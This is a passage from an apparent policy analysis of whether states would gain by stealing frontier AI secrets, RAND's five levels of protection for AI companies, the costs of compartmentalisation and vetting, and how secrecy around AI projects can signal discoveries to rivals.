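| Preparation time (B) | Gain if a public equivalent is 4 months away | Gain if it is 18 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 17 months |
| 12 months | None | 6 months |
| 24 months | None | None |

The formula fails if preparation cannot start until the new model arrives, for example because testers must check each model from scratch. Both routes then face the same delay, and theft gains L − s months however slow the army is. Some of the work in the Pentagon's seven-month move away from Anthropic's models was of this kind. Slow adoption therefore weakens the case for theft most where armed forces can do the slow work in advance.

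The case for stealing AI secrets is strongest in cyber operations, which need the least preparation because spy services already have hackers and the stolen product needs little adaptation. Intelligence analysis comes next, although poor data can delay it. The case is weaker for drones, underwater vehicles and the detection of submarines and launchers, where preparation takes longer and the model is rarely what is missing. A method for breaking encryption may stay useful for an unusually long time, because replacing encryption can take years.

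Analysts can measure some of these delays. Epoch AI and Britain's AISI already estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones. A lag of a year or more would strengthen the case for theft considerably. Evidence on the time from model to fielded system is limited to scattered cases, from Ukraine's two-week approvals to the American missile defence system THAAD, which took 16 years from contract to fielding. Hegseth's order to deploy new models within 30 days offers a test, if the Pentagon publishes the deployment dates. The shelf life of a secret is the hardest to measure, because developers would have to reveal when they first found each insight.

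### RAND's five levels of protection

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set a level of protection against each of their five classes of attacker. Each level builds on the ones below it and on the company's existing protections for its model weights.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Typical additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection, private copies of models for internal tests |
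| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million | Formal secrecy labels, no personal devices, software that flags unusual staff behaviour |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Up to $10 million | Networks cut off from the internet, shielded rooms, travel and publication rules |
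| 5 | Top-priority operations by the strongest states | Up to $1 billion | Security-cleared staff, isolated facilities, no remote work |

The team built the levels from a literature review and the judgements of 20 experts, most of whom attended a May 2025 workshop or contributed to it remotely. They listed 44 ways to obtain an insight, and the experts worried most about those involving people. Even amateurs could use some of the ways, such as exposed passwords and former employees.

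The first two levels are a light burden, and the third begins to slow daily work. At level 4, a company would screen people leaving secure rooms and allow remote work only from approved, fixed locations. Staff would have to report relationships and take holidays, so that a replacement might notice anything odd. The company could also plant false details, known as canary traps, to trace a leak. Level 5 adds further travel restrictions, living quarters on site, and separate suppliers for different compartments, the sealed groups into which the company divides its secrets. Even then, the researchers say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations.

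Compartments limit what one spy can steal, but they also make it harder for researchers to combine ideas. At level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. If a company had ten of them, there would be 45 pairs of compartments whose ideas no single researcher could combine. Publication reviews would also slow outside scientists who might have tested or improved the work.

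Vetting could also exclude many AI researchers in the United States, since American security clearances normally go only to citizens and many of these researchers come from abroad. Steckler notes that researchers of Chinese origin increasingly choose to work in China. If vetting rules pushed more of them to leave, they would take their know-how with them.

The experts largely agreed that strong security was necessary and expensive, but disagreed about when it was worth the disruption. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms, which most of those from intelligence considered essential. Level 5 facilities can take years to build and accredit, so a company that starts now would be protecting insights it has not yet found. Companies may also need government help at the top two levels.

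Arnold proposes regulating AI models in three tiers according to risk. Low-risk models would be unregulated, and the middle tier would require safety evaluations and some secrecy. The government would treat the most dangerous models and the methods for building them as state secrets, and staff would need federal vetting and clearances. The thresholds between tiers would depend partly on a model's capacity for strategic planning and its potential for military use. Most research would remain open, but the classification would show which models the government considers militarily important.

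### Secrecy as a signal

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He took the silence as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme. Spies had already sent Moscow reports of British work, so the silence was only one reason for the Soviet programme that followed.

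Secrecy reveals more when a government uses it selectively. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that an American company has made a strategically important discovery. If the government would lock the company down 90% of the time after a discovery and 5% of the time otherwise, a lockdown raises the rival's estimate to 67%. If the government instead imposed precautionary lockdowns 30% of the time when there was no discovery, the estimate would rise only to 25%. Permanent rules for every leading developer would reveal nothing about any particular discovery. Routine protection introduced early is therefore less alarming to rivals than a sudden lockdown.

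Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardened its project while refusing demands for transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja would take this as confirmation of hostile intent. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint, assurance and resilience to threats of preventive war. Weak security can also speed up a race, because a rival that steals a leading model catches up and gives the leader a reason to hurry.

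A state could reduce the conflict by protecting its methods while disclosing the scale of its projects. Shielded rooms and vetted staff would keep spies from learning an insight, but would not hide a large data centre from satellites or protect it from attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest verifying where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Such checks could show a rival how much computing power a project had, but not whether a secret insight let the project do ten times as much with it.
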